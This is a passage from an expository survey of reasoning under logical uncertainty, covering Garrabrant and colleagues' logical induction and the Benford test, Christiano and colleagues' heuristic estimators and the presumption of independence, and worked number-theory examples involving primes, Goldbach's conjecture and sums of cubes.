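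A better argument concerns what else is true in an impossible world. How probable someone should think it is that 1 = 2, given that 7 = 11, depends on which laws of arithmetic she keeps, and the supposition that 7 = 11 doesn't determine that. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 0 = 4, and if she may also divide by 4 and add 1, she gets 1 = 2 and should answer 1. If she instead thinks of a clock with four hours, 7 and 11 fall in the same place but 1 and 2 don't, so she should answer 0. When she supposes that a coin landed tails, however, she can keep all of logic and arithmetic, and only matters of fact remain to be settled.

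Observations and proofs also differ in timing. Someone can decide when to look at a coin and then think for as long as she likes about what the result means. Thinking about what a proof means is more of the same kind of reasoning that produced the proof, and it may settle further sentences before she has finished updating on the first. *Embedded Agency*, which calls the world of logical uncertainty "much less Bayesian", says that a reasoner smaller than her environment will have to make updates that don't fit the standard framework.

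These arguments don't undermine Pettigrew's rule, since the same arithmetic gives the right answer for the calculator, the truth table and the two programs. But they suggest that the rule is harder to apply to a proof than to an observation. Logic determines what each possibility contains when the reasoner is uncertain about a coin, but she has to decide this herself when she is uncertain about an unproved theorem. Demski's result shows that if a program can compute her credences, there will always be true theorems that can mislead her.

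## Revising probabilities with limited computation by logical induction

Conditioning requires a reasoner to start with coherent credences, and no program can compute coherent credences that are certain of basic arithmetic. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and two overlapping groups of co-authors published proposals that take a different approach. They described how a program's probabilities should behave over an endless series of mathematical questions, then constructed a program that meets that description.

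### The Benford test

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this pattern, called Benford's law. The number 3^k begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀ 3 is irrational.

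*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) applies Benford's law to powers of 3 that are too large to compute, written in arrow notation. 3 ↑ 3 means 3³ = 27, and each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. So 3 ↑↑ 3 is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3 ↑↑↑ 3 is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7, but probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third. Although that digit isn't random, someone who has to estimate quickly how likely it is to be 1 can hardly do better than 0.301.

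A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the number with n arrows begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The program's time limit may be generous, but it grows more slowly than the numbers do. Because a program could pass with the answer built in, a general version of the test covers every "irreducible pattern", a series of provable or refutable sentences that no program working within the time limit can distinguish from tosses of a coin with some probability p of heads.

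To make this exact, suppose a program K bits long picks out some of the sentences in the series. Among the first m that it picks, the proportion of true ones must differ from p by less than

c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. A real coin would meet this condition with probability 1. Longer programs get a wider margin, since anyone who tries enough complicated selection rules will find one that fits the past results by luck.

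For each candidate probability, the algorithm that passes the general test searches for a short program that describes a class containing the sentence, and compares the probability with the proportion of the class's settled members that are true. It also searches for programs that pick out a part of the class where that proportion is different. Suppose 30% of the settled claims about first digits are true, but 60% of those with an even number of arrows are. Then 0.30 is a poor probability for a claim with an even number of arrows.

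Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern. It therefore passes the original test if the sentences about arrows form such a pattern, which is plausible but unproved. However, it gives each sentence a single probability and has no way to revise it given more time. It is also not designed to satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit of unlimited computing power. Demski's approximation does converge to coherent probabilities, but it may start by giving 6/7 to each of the ten possible digits.

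### Theorems, prices and traders

*Logical Induction*, published later the same year by Garrabrant and colleagues, combines the two goals. Each day, a deductive process publishes a finite set of sentences, and it never withdraws any. Dₙ is the set of all sentences it has published by day n. In the paper's main example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof at most n characters long.

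On each day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as her credence in φ. Because she has to post a number each day, her prices reflect what she believes now rather than what she could work out. For example, most people could work out whether a sum of fourteen 1s written in a row is even, but they would have to count first.

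A trader is a program that produces a trading rule for each day. The rule determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. The program's running time on day n must be at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

Trading rules must be continuous because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader whose rule was to buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. A continuous rule has to change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between the trader does neither.

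Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. An assignment of true or false to every sentence is a world on day n if it treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly and makes everything in Dₙ true. It need not respect "for every" or the laws of arithmetic until the deductive process has published the relevant theorems. On an early day, Goldbach's conjecture can therefore be true in a world where "100 is the sum of two primes" is false. These worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that every reasoner is assumed to know the truth tables.

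Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the trades a trader makes, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be their total value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is a day and W is a world on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed amount, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market, given by a computable series of prices, that no efficient trader exploits. A Dutch book argument forbids any sure loss at all, whereas this criterion forbids only unlimited losses to an opponent with limited computing power and limited risk.

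### Three trades

Suppose shares of φ and ¬φ each cost 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives 1.20 dollars. In every world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes 1 dollar and keeps 20 cents. If the prices never change and the trader repeats this every day, its holdings are worth 0.2 × n dollars in every world on day n. The trader exploits the market, even if the deductive process never publishes φ or ¬φ. But if the reasoner corrects her prices after ten days, the trader's gain stops at 2 dollars, which does not violate the criterion.

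Other trades exploit the market only because the deductive process publishes a theorem. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the process publishes the sentence on day 100. On day 99, the trader has still lost $49.50 in worlds where the sentence is false. From day 100 onwards, it has made 50 cents for each day of trading in every remaining world, so it exploits the market. If the process never published the sentence, the trader's possible losses would grow without limit, and the same trades would not count as exploitation.

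A trader can also profit from undecidable sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two such sentences, φ and ψ, for which (φ ∨ ψ) is a theorem. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in total. Once the process publishes (φ ∨ ψ), φ or ψ (or both) is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars.

### The algorithm

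The main result is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. The program sets the prices for each day in four steps:

1. *List the traders.* One can list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the kth trader is whatever the kth program produces within the number of steps that its polynomial allows, or no trade if it produces nothing usable in time. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list.
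2. *Cap their losses.* For each trader and each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, make a copy that scales down its trades whenever they could leave it more than b dollars in debt in some world.
3. *Combine the copies.* Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), let trader k join on day k, and add up all the weighted trades. The paper calls the result a trading firm.
4. *Find prices.* Choose prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever world is actual.

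The last step uses an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the firm's rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares in a sentence only if they cost a dollar and sells them only if they cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. These prices may be numbers that no program can write out exactly, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

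Suppose a firm that trades shares in one sentence has two members. At price p, the first wants to buy 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second wants to buy 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. Their orders add up to 2.1 − 3p, which is 0 when p = 0.7. This price is an average of their estimates, 0.9 and 0.3, in which the first counts twice as much because that member orders twice as many shares for the same gap between estimate and price.

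The firm's gains over all days add up to less than 1 dollar, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would contain a copy of that trader with a budget large enough to do the same. The copy's gains would be unlimited even after being multiplied by its weight, and the other copies could lose at most 2 dollars in total. The firm's gains would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the 1-dollar limit guaranteed by the way the algorithm chose the prices.

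### Prices that converge and add up

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their method to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and prove that ten more follow. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

For example, the prices of φ and ¬φ must approach a total of 1. Let

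xₙ = 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ),

and consider a trader who buys xₙ shares of each sentence on day n, or sells them if xₙ is negative. The two purchases cost xₙ × (1 − xₙ) dollars, and the shares are worth xₙ dollars in every world, so the trader gains xₙ². At 60 cents each, xₙ is −0.2 and the gain is 4 cents. The rule is continuous and quick to compute, and its total gain after n days is x₁² + … + xₙ² in every world. This sum must have an upper bound, or the trader would exploit the market, so xₙ tends to 0.

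Each single price also settles down:

P∞(φ) = the limit of Pₙ(φ) as n grows, which exists for every φ.

If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

The limiting probabilities, P∞, are coherent. They assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and they define a probability distribution over the complete theories that extend the axioms. The uncomputability result implies that the prices on any particular day can't all be coherent. The criterion allows incoherence to last only as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited money from it.

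### Believing theorems before the proofs arrive

A simple proof search also converges to the right answer on theorems. One can price everything at 0 and raise a sentence to 1 when its proof appears. The more remarkable property of logical inductors is that their prices can run ahead of the proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a series of theorems that some program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. Then

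Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms can't prove this in general. Let φₙ state that it does so on input n. Each φₙ is provable by running the program, but the deductive process might not output φₙ until day 2ⁿ. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n it can be near 1 almost 2ⁿ days before the deductive process outputs φₙ.

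To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share on such a day, hold it until φₙ was published, and then repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than one purchase at risk, so it would exploit the market. The full proof replaces the sudden purchase with a gradual one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might have learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

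The theorem also applies to strings whose syntax would take too long to check, because "The nth program halts and prints a well-formed string" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. If a simple rule generates programs that all do so, the probability that the logical inductor assigns to this sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the nth program would take far longer than n days.

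If instead none of the programs ever halts, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, even if the axioms can't prove that the programs run forever. But the price of "the program eventually halts" need not approach 0. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, a program that searches for a counterexample and prints "p" if it finds one will never print anything, yet the price of "it prints a sentence" does not approach 0.

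### Hard digits and calibration

When no efficient method can predict the truth of a series of sentences, the prices approach the frequency with which they are true. For a provable or refutable series that is pseudorandom with frequency p,

Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n grows.

A series is pseudorandom in this sense if no efficient rule, including rules that use the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite part of it with a different frequency. If the first digits of the numbers written with arrows are pseudorandom, a logical inductor passes the Benford test. The prices of the ten candidates for a remote digit of π also approach 0.1 each if π's digits are pseudorandom. If the digits are partly predictable, the ten prices may differ, but their total still approaches 1, because exactly one candidate is true.

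Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Suppose a program can efficiently write down a sequence of provable or refutable sentences, and for infinitely many n, the nth sentence has a price between 0.75 and 0.85 on day n. If the proportion of true sentences among these converges, its limit lies between 0.75 and 0.85.

The proviso about convergence matters because the proportion of true sentences may never settle, even when the prices are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series in which the first sentence, the next ten, the next hundred and so on form clusters. All the sentences in a cluster share one truth value, which depends on whether some remote digit of π is even, so 50 cents is a reasonable price for each sentence. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together. After a true cluster, at least 90% of the sentences so far are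 true, and after a false one, at most 10% are, so the proportion is far from 50% most of the time. For such series, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the right range. A stronger guarantee holds if the reasoner learns whether earlier sentences are true before she prices the next one.

### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If the axioms don't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if they don't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. A trader with 1 dollar is enough to show the first claim. It spends 50 cents on φ when the price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, so each purchase buys at least one share. Since the axioms don't refute φ, there is always a world consistent with them in which φ is true and every share pays out. If the price tended to 0, the trader would keep buying shares for a total of 1 dollar, and its possible gains would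 be unlimited.

The limit has a higher guaranteed minimum when φ is simpler. If φ isn't refutable and the shortest program that prints it is κ bits long, P∞(φ) is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is the same positive constant for every sentence. Theories also get a positive probability, even when they have infinitely many axioms.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor for it never becomes certain of that. It does become confident of finite versions of the claim: for any computable function f, the probability it assigns at step n to "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows.

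### Compared with conditioning

Publishing a theorem ψ removes the worlds in which ψ is false. This changes what each trader's past purchases could be worth, and therefore how much its budget still allows it to trade. The algorithm sets the next day's prices to balance the new orders, and never conditions on the newly published theorems.

In the example with two traders, the price was 0.7. Suppose a new theorem shows that the optimistic trader has lost most of its money on other sentences, and its order shrinks to a tenth of its former size. The orders then add up to 0.2 × (0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0.48 − 1.2p, and the price falls to 0.4. The theorem affects the price even if it has no direct logical connection with the sentence, because it is evidence about which trader's predictions to trust. In the real algorithm, so many traders contribute to each price that the reasons for a change would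 be hard to follow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the theory, acknowledges that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent" and leaves open the possibility of a more principled account of single revisions.

Ordinary conditioning can still be used to add new axioms. Dividing Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) by Pₙ(ψ) every day and capping the result at 1 gives new prices that form a logical inductor for the axioms together with ψ. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of prices of 0.12 for (φ ∧ ψ) and 0.01 for ψ, which without the cap would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. One can also start with a logical inductor for pure logic and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one after another.

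Conditioning can't raise a probability of 0, but a logical inductor's price for a theorem may be 0 for a while and still converge to 1. Demski's troll also has less power over a logical inductor. He may push the price of φ up and down for a time by choosing which theorems to publish, but not forever, because every price converges.

Demski's objection that a reasoner who doesn't condition will disapprove of her own future revisions also doesn't apply to a logical inductor in the long run. For any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can generate efficiently, and any suitable later day f(n), the difference between the price Pₙ(φₙ) on day n and the market's estimate that day of φₙ's price on day f(n) tends to 0. So the market's prices don't persistently stay below its own estimates of later prices.

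This works even for sentences about the prices. If the nth sentence states that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

### No guarantee on any particular day

All these theorems concern limits, and the criterion allows any behaviour for a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we change all its prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting them to 0 on day 23. The criterion alone therefore gives no guarantee to someone who has to bet on one digit of π on a particular day.

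The algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires, but not enough to help. One trader, number k on the list, profits when the prices of φ and ¬φ don't add up to 1. It never loses money, so no cap affects it, and its copies have a total weight of 2^(−k). The firm gains less than 1 dollar in all, and the other copies lose at most 2 dollars in all, so this trader's total gain is less than 3 × 2^k dollars. It gains at least 4 cents on any day when the two prices add up to 1.2 or more, so there can be at most 75 × 2^k such days after day k. For k = 100, this bound for the single sentence φ is about 10^32 days.

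Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the poor convergence bounds and describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also show that checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice. Every second member of an efficiently computable series forms another such series, so the prices eventually keep up with two sentences a day, or with n² sentences by day n, though again there is no date by which this must happen.

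The algorithm is also slow. To test one list of prices on a day when the firm trades in m sentences, it may have to check 2^m combinations of truth values, and it may have to test a great many lists. Each trader runs in polynomial time, but the market has to simulate all of them and then find prices that none can beat. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that restricting the traders further, for example to n² steps, would make the market faster but also "dumber", because its prices would miss any pattern that takes longer to detect.

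*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation she needs for a given task. This is a serious gap in a theory of limited reasoning, because the theorems describe what a logical inductor will eventually achieve but don't help anyone judge whether a poor answer after an hour's computing is due to a flaw in the reasoner or the difficulty of the question.

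### Analogies and reasons

In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked how logical induction explains why a mathematician finds a conjecture plausible. Following George Pólya, he thinks analogy is central. Leonhard Euler, for example, treated (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial and factorised it, long before anyone could justify the step. Corfield did not expect logical induction to explain much about such judgements.

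Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop the theory, replied that a logical inductor will use any analogy that an efficient program can turn into predictions. Suppose a program can list two series of hard sentences whose corresponding members are usually either both true or both false. The prices of corresponding sentences will approach each other, except where the market has a better way to predict one of them. He added that if mathematicians have a repeatable way of making good guesses, some efficient trader presumably uses it, and the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as those guesses.

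The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of two neatly matched series. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and his second argument avoids the problem by leaving the details of the guessing to the trader. But it shows only that the prices will match the mathematician's success, without explaining her reasons. Yuan found this acceptable because how people actually use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, whereas the theory describes how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

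### Later work

*Embedded Agency* calls logical induction "an early attempt" at extending Solomonoff's general theory of prediction to mathematical uncertainty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the subject to decisions and games. It develops a theory of rational choice for agents who may face bets on remote digits of π or planning problems too hard to solve. Assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions when such agents are part of each other's environments, as when the players of a game try to predict one another. The paper also characterises the strategies that its agents can converge to when they play against each other.

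Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies logical induction to programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. One well-known program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If its limited search ends without a proof, it treats an opponent who will almost certainly cooperate the same as one who almost certainly won't. While the search continues, a logical inductor would give it a probability that the opponent will cooperate.

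It is also unclear what the price of a sentence means if nobody can ever settle whether the sentence is true. A logical inductor puts a price on every such sentence, but the shares never pay out, so traders can profit only by reselling them or combining them with others. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) says that the games and decision problems in earlier work on limited reasoners avoid this difficulty because each depends on a question that a finite calculation can answer by the time the reward is due. The paper considers paying people for their beliefs about harder sentences through tradable assets or scoring rules, and reports that neither kind of mechanism exists for a class of sentences that includes all those with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

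## Estimating a single mathematical claim without a proof

Logical induction gives no guarantee on any particular day, but mathematicians can often roughly estimate within minutes how likely a claim is to be true. A standard example is the claim that some large number is prime.

### A number near 10^100

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10^100 this is about one in 230, so someone who knows only a number's size can assign a probability of about 0.0043 that it is prime. If she sees that the number is odd, she can double the probability, because half of the numbers are even and none of those is prime. Ruling out divisibility by 3 removes a third of the remaining numbers but none of the primes, which multiplies the probability by 3/2. In general, ruling out divisibility by a prime p multiplies the probability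 by p/(p − 1).

| What she has found out | Factor | Probability of being prime |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size | – | 0.0043 |
| The number is odd | 2 | 0.0087 |
| 3 does not divide it | 3/2 | 0.0130 |
| 5 does not divide it | 5/4 | 0.0163 |
| 7 does not divide it | 7/6 | 0.0190 |

For a number picked at random near 10^100, each step in estimating the probability that it is prime is ordinary conditioning. Applying the result to a given number that nobody picked at random is risky, because it requires assuming that whatever else distinguishes the number has nothing to do with whether it is prime.

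The number 10^100 + 1 shows how this can fail. It passes all four checks in the table, so its estimated probability of being prime is 0.0190. But it equals x²⁵ + 1 with x = 10⁴, and x + 1 always divides x²⁵ + 1, so 10,001 divides it. Anyone who notices the pattern can lower the probability to 0 without long division.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) applies the same factors to a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. It is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so its probability of being prime is about 22% and the bet looks very good. But 7614829 = 271 × 28099, so the bet loses. The loss doesn't make the estimate bad, because an event with a 22% probability usually doesn't happen. The estimate would have been bad if the friend could have factorised the number, because the offer would then have been evidence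 that the number was composite.

### Presuming independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning exact. Someone who has probabilities for A and B, but knows nothing about how A and B are related, multiplies the two probabilities to get a probability for A ∧ B. If she later notices a connection, she revises the result. The mathematician Terence Tao stated much the same rule in 2012.

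The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is the number 2 above it. Multiplying these probabilities as if the events were independent gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This grows without limit, so the conjecture gets probability 1. The known connections between the two events, such as that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the count by about 30% but don't change the conclusion. The same method also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

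Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about an estimate. The number of twin primes in some range may differ from the estimate by chance, or the person making the estimate may have overlooked a connection. The probability accounts only for chance, so it can be 1 even when the claim is false.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* discusses a prediction by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger that a paper around 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. Presuming independence already gives a much higher probability. An even number n splits into two smaller numbers in about n/2 ways, and both parts are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². At 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer search stopped, the expected number of splits into two primes is about 10¹⁵. If the splits are independent, the chance that no split gives two primes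 is about e to the power −10¹⁵, and the total chance over all larger even numbers is still negligible.

The same calculation gives an equally high probability to the false claim that every large odd number is the sum of two primes. One of the primes would have to be 2, and infinitely many odd numbers, such as 27, are 2 more than a composite number. Nobody knows of a similar obstacle for even numbers, but the figure of e to the power −10¹⁵ doesn't allow for one. Anyone betting on the conjecture has to allow for that possibility separately, and it will account for much more of their doubt than the calculated figure.

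The presumption of independence can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose we want the probability that a number near 10^100 is prime, meaning that no smaller prime divides it. If divisibility by each prime p is an independent event with probability 1/p, the answer is the product of the factors (1 − 1/p). By a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874, the product over all primes below 10^100 is about 0.0024. But checking primes up to the square root is enough, and the product over those is about 0.0049. The correct figure is 0.0043. The events aren't independent, since a number can't have two prime factors that are both above its square root.

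### What an estimator takes in

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and stays agnostic if the proof doesn't work. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that always gives a number. It takes a formula for some quantity X and a set S of arguments, and outputs an estimate G(X | S). For a claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate is a probability. The program doesn't look for arguments itself, and its estimate is only as good as the ones it receives. They ask for six properties:

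- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | S) = a × G(X | S) + b × G(Y | S).
- One can turn any proof that X ≥ 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments S contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If S gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | S) = G(X | S) × G(Y | S).

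The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason". In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six.

The third property applies only once someone supplies a proof. Suppose we instead required an estimate of at least 0 for every quantity that is in fact at least 0. If X is 7, then X − 7 and 7 − X are both 0, so neither may have a negative estimate. By linearity, these estimates are G(X) − 7 and 7 − G(X), so G(X) must be exactly 7. This would again require logical omniscience, because the program would need the right value of every quantity from the start.

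A simple estimator that relies on proofs alone takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. It breaks linearity, which requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Suppose A and B are unrelated quantities, each 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each get the estimate 1/2, for a total of 2, although exactly one of them is 1 and so their sum is 1.

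One could also presume independence at every step. In Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), let p and q each be true with probability 1/2. Since (p → q) is false only when p is true and q is false, its probability is 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In the same way, ((p → q) → p) gets 1 − 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, and the whole law gets 1 − 5/8 × 1/2 = 11/16. The right answer is 1. The calculation goes wrong because it treats the three occurrences of p as independent.

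Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, a small logical circuit with three inputs, for which the method gives 30/64 instead of the correct 2/8. They also describe a more refined estimator that keeps track of any correlations someone points out, but it often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

### Requirements that conflict

Even an ideal reasoner can't ensure that every valid argument brings its estimate closer to the truth, so Christiano and colleagues leave this off their list of desirable properties. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed, as Demski's troll does with theorems.

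Combining arguments is also difficult. Suppose we want to count the round trips that visit every town once on a network of one-way roads. A first estimate multiplies the number of possible trips by the chance that all their roads exist. Counting the roads that leave each town gives a better estimate, and so does counting the roads that arrive. If the first count halves the original estimate and the second reduces it to three-fifths, presuming independence again suggests reducing it to three-tenths. Christiano and colleagues use a version in which roads have weights, and there the combined estimate usually improves on both. But it can be worse than the original when a few roads carry most of the weight. Their calculation picks roads at random, and picking the same road twice means leaving one town twice and arriving at another twice, so the two corrections are strongly related. Allowing for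 repeated picks fixes the estimate, but only after someone notices the problem.

### Sums of two cubes

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s. For n = 3, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists.

For a given a, there are a sums a³ + b³ with b no larger than a, and they all lie between a³ and 2a³. About 0.26a perfect cubes lie in the same range, so each sum has a chance of about 0.26/a² of being a cube, and the expected number of solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ for each a is about 0.26/a. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the total expected number of solutions, and if the cases are independent, a solution is certain to exist. For fourth powers, the expected number for each a shrinks much faster, and Christiano and colleagues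 get a probability of 2.8% that a solution exists.

A search gives only weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. The estimate predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and finding none would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The estimate wrongly treats the cases as independent. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. This discovery was much easier than Wiles's proof and came centuries earlier.

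A failed search does not refute such an estimate. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. Presuming independence suggests that there are infinitely many solutions but they are very rare. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues think the case of cubes is unusual. They sampled from a list of 105 Wikipedia articles on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they can't rule out their own bias or tell how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

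### Errors that nobody could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from what it has already taken into account. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

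Before the first proof arrives, the best prediction of the next estimate should still be 90. If it were 91, the current estimate should already be 91. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run. Christiano and colleagues also want the error to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates, since otherwise adding a multiple of one of those estimates would improve the result.

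Both conditions are awkward to use because they concern the program's estimates of its own output. A program could meet the first by a trick, recognising questions about its own later estimates and answering with its current one. The conditions also give little guidance on simple questions, where it would help most.

In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues therefore try an external test, which requires an estimator's errors to average 0 over a known collection of problems, including when the errors are weighted by simple predictors. In one case study, about products of correlated random quantities, finding a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. The other case study concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row so that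 no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. One estimator of the permanent passes the test but sometimes gives a negative answer for a table of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A natural alternative avoids negative answers but fails the test. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

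More recent work compares structure-based estimates with sampling on narrower problems. Sampling is impractical for very rare events, since telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but examining the structure may distinguish them quickly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with many units in each layer and random weights. Its method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The paper credits Neyman and co-authors (2025) with the general conjecture that a method based on structure can match or beat any estimation procedure. Random weights are a favourable case for such a method because the network has not yet learned any structure that an independence assumption could miss.

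### Hiding a digit of π in an experiment

One can also learn about a mathematical constant by experiment. I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who keeps selected information from a statistician. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use such an assistant in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* to answer Savage's question about how someone can be unsure of a digit of π and learn about it.

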